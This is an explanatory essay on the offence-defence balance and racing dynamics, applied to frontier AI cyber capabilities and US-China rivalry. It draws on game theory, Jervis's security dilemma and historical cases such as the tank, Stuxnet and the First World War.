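# Offence-defence balance and racing dynamics in frontier AI and other strategic technologies

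## Background: attackers, defenders and rivals

The offence-defence balance is the amount of resources an attacker needs to succeed relative to what the defender needs to prevent it. A race is a competition in which the reward depends on being ahead of a rival, so each side has more reason to hurry when the other speeds up. Scholars of war and diplomacy developed both ideas to explain fortresses, battleships and nuclear missiles. Researchers, companies and governments now apply them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

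On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Maintainers who learn of such a flaw can fix it, but an attacker who finds it first can exploit it until they do. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. OpenAI later gave the same reason, in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, for supplying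 its own models to approved defenders.

Anthropic also called these capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360 Security Technology, saw that lead as a threat. On 24 June he presented a flaw-finding tool as China's answer to Mythos. The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports his argument that American organisations could scan Chinese software for weaknesses while Chinese companies had nothing comparable, and that a weapon of this kind "cannot be held only by others". He said China should start at once, even though its models had not caught up.

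Zhou sells security products, so his warnings are partly advertising, and Reuters could not verify what 360 said its tool had found. His reasoning would hold even if the tool were worse than he claims. In June the US government had also ordered Anthropic to stop exporting a weaker model related to Mythos. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that Zhou took the order as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly.

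### Two separate questions

Whether an advance helps attackers more than defenders is a separate question from whether rivals who believe they are in a race move faster, and take less care, than they would otherwise choose. People often confuse the two, but a technology can raise one concern without the other. Vaccine makers compete hard to be first with a product designed to protect people. Nobody races to develop better bricks, even though a brick can break a shop window that costs far more.

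The questions affect each other. Where attack is easy, falling behind a rival is more dangerous, so there is more reason to hurry. A developer in a hurry has less time to find out whether its product will help attackers.

### The vocabulary of cyber attack

Many examples in this subject come from software, and four terms recur. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner does not want. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's developers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it.

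Much can happen between these stages, as the case of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 per cent of websites, showed in 2026. Its maintainers had known of an underlying bug since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 30 July 2026 researchers at Calif, a Californian security firm, began an audit with OpenAI's tools, and by 11 August they had found an exploitable flaw. The patch came out on 21 October. Four days earlier, someone had tried an exploit on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026).

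So for some time the flaw was real but, as far as anyone knew, nearly harmless. A security executive told Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, that defenders have always relied on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" to give them more time, and he thinks that gap is closing fast. A patch also protects only those who install it. About a week after the release, 32.5 million PHP services still ran vulnerable versions, according to a count in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

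Attackers also face difficulties, because an exploit that works in a demonstration is harder to carry out against a live system. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though others may yet come to light. The number of flaws an AI model finds is therefore a weak guide to whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage.

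### The competitors

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides Chinese developers into large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance) and a handful of start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai). Most of the Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download. Late-2026 estimates in that article and in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the Chinese companies roughly six to nine months behind the American ones.

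Like the companies, the US and Chinese governments are rivals in AI. The US government has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". The two governments have long accused each other of hacking critical infrastructure, so each has to treat the other as a potential attacker while defending its own networks.

### The prisoner's dilemma

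Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of such rivalries. In both, two AI developers, A and B, can each hold back, by finishing safety tests before release, or hurry, by skipping some. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

In a race that is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. The name comes from a story about two suspects held in separate cells. Each can shorten his own sentence by informing on the other, but both would serve less time if they both kept quiet than if they both informed.

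| | B holds back | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by hurrying. A therefore gets one point more by hurrying, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both hurry and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call the self-serving move, here hurrying, "defecting".

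The cell where both developers hurry is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. This is the only one here, because in the better cell, where both hold back, either developer could gain a point by hurrying.

The damage comes from an externality, a cost or benefit to others that the actor does not count. When A switches from holding back to hurrying, A gains 1 and B loses 3, whatever B does. If both switch, each gains 1 from its own haste and loses 3 from the other's, so each falls from 3 to 1.

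Some of the harm may also fall on people whose payoffs aren't in the table. If a model released in a hurry helps thieves empty bank accounts, the account holders' losses appear in neither developer's payoff. Externalities can also be benefits. One full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors maintain PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Nearly all the benefit of making PHP safer goes to other people, which helps explain why so few people work on it.

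### The assurance game

The assurance game, or stag hunt, differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one payoff. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Suppose the payoff for hurrying alone is 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a badly tested model also harms the company that made it.

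| | B holds back | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A hurries | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B holds back (3 against 2) and to hurry if B hurries (1 against 0). The game has three Nash equilibria: both hold back, both hurry, or each decides by a coin toss. Both developers prefer the first, but a developer will still hurry if it doubts that its rival will hold back.

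Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is 3*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* if it hurries. Holding back has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2, so A must think B is more likely than not to hold back.

In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is again worth 3*p*, but hurrying is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Hurrying is worth one point more at every value of *p*, so A does better to hurry even if it trusts B completely.

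### Why it matters which game the rivals are in

In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 1 point for hurrying is enough if every offender is penalised. The penalty has to be more than 2 points if inspectors catch half of the offenders, and more than 10 if they catch a tenth. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on verification, which is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

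In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back as long as it can see that the other is doing the same. Inspections, shared test results, open channels between officials and a record of kept promises all help to show this. An agreement without penalties may therefore be enough, although it would be worthless in a prisoner's dilemma.

How much A must trust B depends on what happens to a side that holds back alone. Suppose that side loses 3 points instead of breaking even, because its rival can use the head start to break into its networks. A's expected payoff from holding back falls to 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), and A must now be more than 80 per cent sure that B will hold back too. This is one way the offence-defence balance feeds a race, since the more an attacker can do with a lead, the surer each side must be of the other before it holds back.

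It is hard to tell from outside which game the developers are playing. Both sides hurrying is an equilibrium in each game, so watching them hurry doesn't show which one it is. Their statements are also weak evidence, because in both tables a developer that intends to hurry gains if its rival holds back, and so has a motive to sound cooperative. An observer could tell the games apart by knowing how each side would act if it were certain that the other had stopped.

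Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that are not slowing down would pull ahead. That sounds like the position of a player in an assurance game. But he also wants the lead to be as large as possible, and a player who values being ahead for its own sake is closer to one in a prisoner's dilemma.

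Qian argues that the American fear of losing to China owes more to perceptions than to benchmarks, which have consistently shown Chinese models behind. A government that overestimates a rival's progress will think holding back alone is worse than it is, and so will insist on more trust before it holds back. Better measurements would help only if officials changed their beliefs in response.

Hackers and software companies came to cooperate on disclosing software flaws, though that cooperation has partly collapsed. According to Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, companies in the 1990s often ignored or threatened hackers who reported flaws to them. The hackers began publishing the flaws, which forced companies to fix them but also helped criminals exploit them. By the 2010s, researchers customarily told the company privately, gave it time to write a patch, and only then published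 the flaw. Google's flaw-finding team gives companies 90 days. The custom held without a central designer because following it gave researchers the credit and rewards they wanted and gave companies the time they wanted.

Meanwhile the US National Security Agency was secretly buying zero-days and keeping them for espionage, assuming that no other country would find them. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the practice in 2013. In 2021 China passed a law that gives companies 48 hours to report any flaw they learn of to a government ministry and forbids researchers to publicise zero-days. Che sees the law as China's response in kind. Flaws that governments keep to themselves leave everyone who runs the software vulnerable, including both countries' own citizens.

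On that reading, the two governments ended up in the bad equilibrium of an assurance game, and the Chinese government might have kept to the old custom if the Americans had. But a journalist who has studied the trade told Che that exploits from China-linked hackers multiplied after the law. The Chinese government gains so much from hoarding that it may have wanted to hoard whatever the Americans did, in which case the prisoner's dilemma fits better.

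A game with two players and one choice each is a drastic simplification. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) follows earlier writers in counting five AI races between nations: to develop artificial general intelligence, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global market, to apply it in armies and intelligence services, and to avoid a race to the bottom in safety. The same rivals could face a prisoner's dilemma in one of these and an assurance game in another. The available remedies also depend on who the rivals are. If American companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, their government can pass a law and fine those who break it. No authority stands above the American and Chinese governments, so they would have to impose any penalties on each other themselves.

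## What the offence-defence balance is and how it can be measured

The risk a side takes by holding back alone depends partly on how few resources its rival would need to attack it. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about how to define this quantity and whether anyone can measure it. Most of them had armies and territory in mind, so their definitions need some adapting to fit software or viruses.

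### The competing definitions

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the idea its best-known form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He defined attack as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He suggested two tests. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait.

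The two tests can give different results. Suppose fortifications are cheap, but both sides keep their aircraft in the open, where a surprise raid would destroy them. Defence then looks strong on the test of spending, but on the test of existing forces, the side that strikes first has the advantage. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranked Jervis's article among the most influential on international relations of the previous 25 years, and later writers have spent much of their effort clarifying what it left imprecise.

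In *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995), Sean Lynn-Jones kept spending as the test. He defined the balance as the resources a state must invest in offence to offset an adversary's investment in defence, and he attributed shifts in it to technology. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), Van Evera defined the balance much more broadly, as how feasible conquest is, and included military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy as factors alongside technology.

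The broad version makes it hard to disprove the claim that war is more likely when offence has the advantage. If a country's lack of allies counts as an offensive advantage for its neighbours, then so does almost anything else that tempts an aggressor. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reports that several critics called Van Evera's main prediction tautological for this reason.

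Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), proposed measuring the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They let technology, geography and nationalism affect this ratio, but tried to exclude differences in wealth and military skill. If "take territory" is replaced with "succeed", the ratio also applies to breaking into a computer network. The rest of this discussion uses "balance" in this sense.

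### The ratio with numbers

Suppose a defender spends 100 on protecting something, and an attacker would have to spend 300 to get past that protection. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 3, and a higher ratio is better for the defender. If a new technology halves the attacker's cost, the ratio falls to 1.5.

| | Defender spends | Attacker must spend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 100 | 300 | 3 |
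| It makes attack half as expensive | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| It also makes the same defence half as expensive | 50 | 150 | 3 |

In the second row, the balance has shifted towards attack, although attack still costs more than defence. In the third row, the balance is back where it began, because the defender can buy the old level of protection for 50. Showing that a technology favours attackers therefore requires evidence of how it changes the cost of defence, as well as evidence that it makes attacks cheaper.

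The ratio also doesn't show who wins, since that depends on what each side can afford. If the defender spends 100, an attacker needs 300 to succeed at a ratio of 3 and 150 at a ratio of 1.5. The technology therefore changes the result only for attackers with budgets between 150 and 300.

The ratio may change as the defender spends more, but if it stays at 1.5, the defender can stop the attacker who has 200 by raising its own spending from 100 to a little over 133. To make the attack cost 300 again, the defender would have to spend 200, twice its original budget.

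### What the balance leaves out

The balance of power compares what the two sides have. A superpower may overrun a small neighbour even where defence is far cheaper than attack, because it can afford the extra expense. Better equipment on one side also counts as power. For example, planes that are invisible to a rival's radar help an air force both attack and defend. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, distinguishes a technology's general effect on attack and defence from the advantage it gives whichever state has the better version, as the Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, explains in its discussion of his work.

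Jervis's test of existing forces detects first-mover advantage, the gain from acting before a rival. This advantage can be large even when attack is expensive. A spy agency that has paid millions for a zero-day has a reason to use it this week if it suspects that the software's maintainers are about to find the same flaw. Attack can also be easy without any advantage in going first, as when an army can starve out a city just as easily in June as in May.

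Deterrence reduces an attacker's willingness to attack, so a country that cannot stop a missile may still be safe if it can threaten to fire one back. It would be a serious mistake to infer from the absence of attacks on such a country that defence is cheap.

The remaining factor is how skilfully each side uses its forces. Glaser and Kaufmann's account of the balance relies heavily on the assumption that both sides use what they have about as well as possible. If a badly led army loses a strong position, they would therefore attribute the loss to its generals and treat the balance as unchanged.

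### Can anyone measure it?

The political scientist Jack Levy surveyed the literature in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) and found that writers used the term "offence-defence balance" to mean quite different things. Some meant how easily an army could take territory. Others meant the characteristics of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needed, or the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that is plausible under one meaning may be implausible, or true by definition, under another. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much use in theoretical work.

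Nuclear weapons favour attack in one sense and defence in another. They make it easy to destroy a city but reckless to invade a country that has them, so writers can correctly reach opposite conclusions depending on which effect they have in mind.

Lynn-Jones more or less conceded the point in 2001. He advised scholars to stop looking for "the" balance and accept that they had several theories about different balances, at the level of the world, a region or a pair of states. This answers Levy, provided each writer specifies which balance they mean. But it also means giving up the claim that whole eras favoured attack or defence, which was a good part of the theory's appeal.

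Critics also object that weapons can't be sorted into offensive and defensive ones, since a soldier can fire a rifle from a trench or while storming one. Lynn-Jones replies that the theory doesn't require this sorting, because the balance depends on how a weapon changes the cost of attack relative to defence once both sides have it. A weapon that helps both attack and defence may still help one more than the other.

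A second objection is that defence always has the advantage, so the balance can't explain why some periods are more violent than others. But a fall in the ratio from 5 to 1.5 makes attack feasible for many more states, even though both numbers favour defence.

States also shape the balance by building forces for the kind of war they want to fight. This is a problem for anyone who treats the balance as a fact of nature that states respond to. The usual reply is that states can only choose among the options that technology and geography offer, and that some of those options are much more expensive than others.

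Glaser and Kaufmann argue that measuring the offence-defence balance is no harder than what military planners routinely do when they estimate the force needed to win a given campaign against a given opponent. Repeating that estimate for different sizes of defending force gives the ratio. Planners often get such estimates wrong, so the argument shows that the balance can be measured in principle, but not how accurately.

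### The tank

The conventional view is that the tank favours attack. It can cross open ground under fire, which infantry could not do in 1915, and it carries its own gun. The German conquest of France in 1940 is usually cited as proof.

Tanks had mixed results in battle. At Cambrai in November 1917, more than 300 British tanks broke through a strong German trench line in a day. Ten days later the Germans, who had no tanks there, counter-attacked and won back much of the ground. In 1940 the Allies had more tanks than the Germans, and some French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. But the French had spread many of theirs out to support infantry, while the Germans had massed theirs in divisions with radios and air support. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British sent three armoured divisions against German positions near Caen after an enormous bombardment. They lost hundreds of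 tanks and did not break through. Tanks can also defend, by rushing to plug a gap or by firing from behind a ridge.

Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, used four test cases: railways, the improvements in artillery and small arms after 1850, the tank, and nuclear weapons. The conventional rule is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Railways fit this rule poorly. They brought an invading army to the frontier quickly, but the invader often had to march from there, while railways also carried the defender's reserves to wherever the invader appeared. Lieber concluded that technology occasionally favours one side, but that leaders' perceptions of the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

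His second conclusion is about what the balance causes, and it could be correct even if the balance were easy to measure. Defenders of the theory dispute it. Van Evera and others blame the First World War partly on a "cult of the offensive", a belief among European leaders that attacking would bring a quick victory, when machine guns and artillery had made it ruinous. If they are right, a mistaken belief about the balance can matter more than the balance itself. But the theory has done poorly in historical tests. Lynn-Jones, who is sympathetic to the theory, lists Fearon, Biddle and Lieber among those who found that it failed to explain who wins battles or how often wars break out.

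In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001), Biddle argued that armies' strategic and tactical choices, which he calls "force employment", affect the ease of attack more than technology does. He reported that a theory built on those choices outperformed the orthodox one. Attackers can spread out, use cover, and keep the defenders' heads down with gunfire while small groups advance. Defenders can hold the front line thinly, place more positions miles behind it and keep reserves back for a counter-attack. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle gives force employment as big a role in deciding battles as numbers or the sophistication of weapons. One of his cases is Goodwood, where tanks, numbers and air power all favoured the attacker, but the Germans had arranged their defence in depth.

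Glaser and Kaufmann can answer that their ratio already assumes good force employment on both sides, so Biddle has explained departures from the balance rather than the balance itself. On that view, France fell in 1940 because the French used their tanks badly. This answer is logically sound but less helpful for a new technology. Armies needed more than twenty years and two world wars to work out what tanks were good for. In 1920 nobody knew the best way to use tanks, so nobody could have calculated a ratio that assumed it.

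### Stuxnet and the value of winning

Cost ratios also leave out how much the outcome matters to each side. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, includes this in her definition, which compares the value of the attack less its cost with the value of the defence less its cost, for a particular attacker and defender. She considers general claims that "cyberspace favours the offence" misguided, because the costs depend so heavily on the skills of the organisations involved.

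Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel. It altered the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran was enriching uranium, and wrecked perhaps a thousand of them. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, although many people had taken it as proof that a few lines of code could now do the work of an air raid. In a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, she adds that it was relatively ineffective, and that sabotaging machinery is often more expensive than preventing the sabotage. The attackers needed to know in detail how the plant's equipment worked, whereas a thief copying a customer database needs no such knowledge.

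She also estimated that the benefits each side perceived were about a hundred times the costs, so the people who decided on the operation probably paid little attention to its cost. A fall in cost matters less to a government in that position than to a criminal with a small profit margin. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs 3 and a government values success at 300. If a new tool halves the cost, the government's net gain rises from 297 to 298.5, an increase of half a per cent, and it does what it would have done anyway. For a criminal who expects to steal 4, the same change raises the profit from 1 to 2.5.

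Slayton's figures warrant caution because Stuxnet is a single case, the attackers' budget is secret, and the result depends on whether Iran's cost includes the broken centrifuges, the clean-up, or years of extra security at every similar plant. Her definition also combines costs with the value each side places on the outcome, which the cost ratio leaves out. If the American government had come to fear an Iranian bomb twice as much, the balance in her sense would have moved towards attack even if no one's technology had changed. The cost ratio is therefore more useful for studying what a technology does, but judging whether an attack is likely also requires knowing those values.

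Her account of where costs come from is perhaps more useful for analysing AI than the Stuxnet numbers. According to the Belfer Center brief, attackers do well mainly because their goals are relatively simple and defenders manage their systems poorly. An AI model that supplies missing skill could reduce either side's costs, and which side gains more will depend on who lacked the skill and who uses the model.

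### What a claim about AI has to specify

CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, named drone swarms and tools for finding software flaws as applications of AI that might help either attack or defence. These applications have little in common, so a single answer about whether AI favours attack or defence is unlikely to fit both. Even "AI favours attackers in software" is too vague to test. A testable claim would name the attacker, the defender, the attacker's goal, what each side can spend, and the time period.

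The attacker's goal can determine whether offence or defence has the advantage. Suppose a criminal has a one in a thousand chance of breaking into any given website. If the goal is to rob one particular bank, the attempt will almost certainly fail. If any of 10,000 equally well-defended sites will do, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent.

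The measurement period matters because attackers and defenders benefit at different times. AI tools would appear to favour attackers if measured just after the PHP patch came out, when many servers still lacked it, but might well appear to favour defenders once most owners had installed it.

Here is an invented claim that someone could test: "In the month after a patch comes out, a criminal group can break into at least one of 1,000 small companies with no security staff for $10,000, down from $50,000, and the companies have not increased their spending on defence." This could be true even if the same AI models left a large power company better protected against a foreign intelligence service over five years.

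## The security dilemma: how fear of attack drives arming

Political scientists wanted to measure the offence-defence balance mainly because they thought it affected how heavily states arm and how often they fight. The balance is connected to both by the security dilemma, a situation in which what one side does to be safer makes the other side less safe.

Herz (1950) gave the problem its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He was writing early in the nuclear stand-off, but he thought the dilemma was as old as human society. Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. This can happen even if no group wants to conquer another.

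The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament at about the same time. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), he saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. But many neighbours do live in peace. This led Jervis to ask "why are we not all dead?" in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is much stronger in some conditions than in others. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain before 1914 could not protect itself without threatening others, because a navy strong enough to protect its imports could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. The British foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer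 to taking Berlin. He was right, but the British navy could still seize German colonies and merchant ships.

Jervis thought the offence-defence balance and offence-defence differentiation determine how strong the dilemma is. Differentiation means whether others can tell weapons or postures meant for attack from those meant for defence.

### Telling attack from defence

Fortresses are the clearest defensive case, since they can't advance. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which would have slowed an invader's supplies but also Russia's own army if it marched west. Some weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops.

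At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker, who has to break through fortifications. Some delegates concluded that only a country's intentions could show what its weapons were for, but Jervis thought this went too far.

When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other, and they get a warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. They can also agree to ban those weapons. But building defences does not prove good intentions. Hitler's government fortified its western border partly to stop France from intervening while Germany put pressure on central Europe.

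### The four worlds

Combining the two variables gives what Jervis called four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell attack from defence** | Arms races and pre-emptive strikes. Case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Some rivalry, with room for restraint. Case: most periods of history |
| **Others can tell attack from defence** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states get a warning. Case: hypothetical only | Little reason to arm heavily or strike first. Case: Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their weapons |

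The top-left case is the worst for a state that only wants to keep what it has, because it must buy the same weapons as an aggressor and attacking may be the best way to protect itself.

At the top right, a peaceful state's forces still worry its neighbours, but they add more to its own safety than they take from anyone else's. It can keep fewer forces than its likely enemy and react slowly to bad news. Western Europe between the wars seems to fit this case. Britain and France expected another trench war, so they thought they could safely adopt a relaxed posture that hardly threatened Germany. That would have worked if Germany had been content with its borders, but it was not, and its army looked for and found a way round the trenches.

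In the bottom-left cell, peaceful states can buy purely defensive forces and watch for neighbours that do not. But such forces may cost so much that even a peaceful state decides to strike first. Jervis's only example was an imaginary one in which two nuclear powers keep their missiles on submarines and have both become good at hunting submarines.

Jervis places Europe before 1914 in the worst world, judging by what its leaders believed, and in the best, judging by what machine guns and trenches could do. The second placement does not quite fit his statement earlier in the article that nobody could have separated offensive from defensive weapons and strategies in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. If that statement is right, pre-war Europe actually belongs at the top right, which is still far safer than its leaders supposed.

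### From fear to war

The argument has four premises:

1. No authority above states can protect them or enforce their promises.
2. No state can be sure what another intends, and a peaceful government may have a warlike successor.
3. The forces that protect a state could also attack its neighbours.
4. Attack has the advantage, or leaders believe that it does.

The first three are enough to make one state's arming alarm another, and the fourth determines how far the reaction goes. Suppose attacking costs twice as much as defending. If state A adds 100 to its forces, state B can offset them with 50. If B's new forces could also attack, A needs another 25 to offset those, then B needs 12.5, and so on. Each addition is half the previous one, so the two states' combined additions never exceed 200.

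If attacking costs only 0.8 times as much as defending, B needs 125 to offset A's 100, A then needs about 156, and B about 195. This growth has no built-in limit, and Lewis Richardson's equations for arms races describe the same kind of runaway growth. But if B can buy fortresses instead, which don't threaten A, then A has no reason to respond and the exchange ends after one round. Differentiation can therefore stop an arms race even when attack is cheaper than defence, as long as B can afford the fortresses.

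Arming leads to war more easily when striking first gives an advantage. Van Evera gives the example of a surprise attack that turns a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. If attackers need three times the defender's forces to win, the surprise achieves little. If they need only one and a half times as many, it can decide the war. Each side knows that the other can make the same calculation.

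Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. As the balance moves from an extreme advantage for defence to one for attack, the outcome switches from certain peace to certain war. Even while peace lasts, states become worse off as attack gets easier, because they have to spend more on arms to deter each other. The model shows that the conclusion can follow from assumptions of this kind, but not how often real states meet them.

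Many states can misjudge a neighbour and survive. As Jervis pointed out, a country is much harder to destroy than a person, and a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does.

### What else easy conquest does

Van Evera attributes ten dangers to easy conquest, including arms races and first strikes. Three of the others concern territory. Easy victories tempt even moderate governments to expand. Frightened governments also expand, to gain defensible borders or essential raw materials. And every state resists its rivals' gains more fiercely, because a rival can use a small conquest to make a larger one.

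A declining power also has more reason to start a preventive war, attacking now because its rival will be stronger later. Strong defences weaken this reason because the state could still protect itself after its decline.

Diplomacy suffers as well. Governments more often present rivals with a *fait accompli*, such as a sudden seizure of territory, which neither side can easily back away from. They sign fewer agreements, because cheating brings a greater advantage and each side demands more verification. They also keep more secrets, which makes verification harder and leads rivals to arm against the worst case they can imagine.

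The tenth danger is that when conquest is easy, states act in ways that make it easier still. They buy more offensive forces, and they support reckless allies because losing them would be too dangerous. One effect works against these dangers, since states rush to help a victim of aggression when they think they might be attacked next, but Van Evera judges that the dangers outweigh it. He also argues that all ten arise when leaders merely believe that conquest is easy, so the theory needs testing against leaders' beliefs as well as weapons.

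### Did a belief in attack cause the First World War?

Bismarck's wars against Austria and France had been quick and decisive, with fairly limited losses, and most European leaders before 1914 expected the next war to be like them. In 1913 General Joffre wanted a larger standing army for France because he thought the war would be settled before the reservists had mobilised. Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for defeating France quickly before turning on Russia. Both sides believed whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation.

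Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbour, so according to Jervis neither side's navy rushed to attack when the war began. The same governments, in the same crisis, felt much less pressure to strike first at sea than on land. This difference is some of the best evidence that beliefs about the offence-defence balance affected the timing of the war.

It is weaker evidence that those beliefs caused the war. The powers had got through several earlier crises without fighting, which Jervis admits his theory can't easily explain. Scott Sagan, in *1914 Revisited* (1986), argued that alliances gave governments good reasons to plan attacks. Russia, for instance, could not have saved France by staying on the defensive while Germany sent most of its army west. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted a war of expansion.

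Jervis thought it partly misleading to ask whether Germany wanted to expand or merely to protect its position, because if attack had the advantage, war looked like the best way to do either. This makes the evidence hard to interpret, and the German war plans can't show which motive mattered more. Fearon complained that scholars had drawn their hypotheses from the 1914 case and then used the same case as the main test of them.

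### The record beyond 1914

Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since 1789, among other cases. He judged that conquest was easier in 1792–1815, 1856–71 and from the 1930s to 1945 than in the years between or since. The incidence of war correlated loosely with how easy conquest was, and more closely with how easy leaders believed it was. The difference comes largely from 1890–1918, when leaders thought conquest was easy although it was very hard.

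These ratings are his own estimates, and they include diplomacy. For 1856–71 he rates military conditions as mixed, and attackers gain the advantage mainly because Britain and Russia had stopped opposing expansion on the continent. Fearon objects that the results of this test depend almost entirely on diplomacy, so the charge of tautology applies here too.

Fearon judges the offence-defence balance by how wars are fought. He counts defence as dominant when roughly equal opponents fight for years with few decisive battles, and attack as dominant when their wars are short and decisive. By this measure, defence was stronger between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1914. But the earlier period had more wars, and on average they were bloodier.

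His explanation is that when attack is strong, a war is more likely to end in total victory or total defeat. An eighteenth-century king could lose a war on his borders and keep his throne. After Napoleon, a ruler who lost might have an enemy army in his capital, and even a greedy ruler might hesitate to risk that. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few leaders in history cited the strength of attack as a reason for caution.

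Fearon's measure has a weakness too. If rulers after 1815 started only the wars they expected to win quickly, those wars would look short and decisive even if attack had become no easier. He also concedes that the theory fits the peace among major powers in the nuclear age and the fact that neighbours fight far more often than distant states, which are harder to invade.

Proponents have called the offence-defence balance the "master key" to war and peace. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested that claim statistically, and their results cast doubt on the theory. They counted wars and militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force, across the whole international system over time. They used event-count models, which estimate how the expected number of conflicts changes with each factor, to test whether shifts in the balance affected conflict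 and whether the balance explained more than rival theories did.

A test of the whole system suits the "master key" claim but is less informative about a particular pair of rivals.

Defensive realists think states mainly want security, while offensive realists think they want as much power as they can get. Rudloff (2013), in *Offensive Realism, Defensive Realism, and the Role of Constraints*, tested both views against data on the major powers from 1820 to 2000 and found little support for either over the period as a whole. All this evidence suggests that the security dilemma can make a rivalry worse, but that the offence-defence balance is a poor predictor of war on its own.

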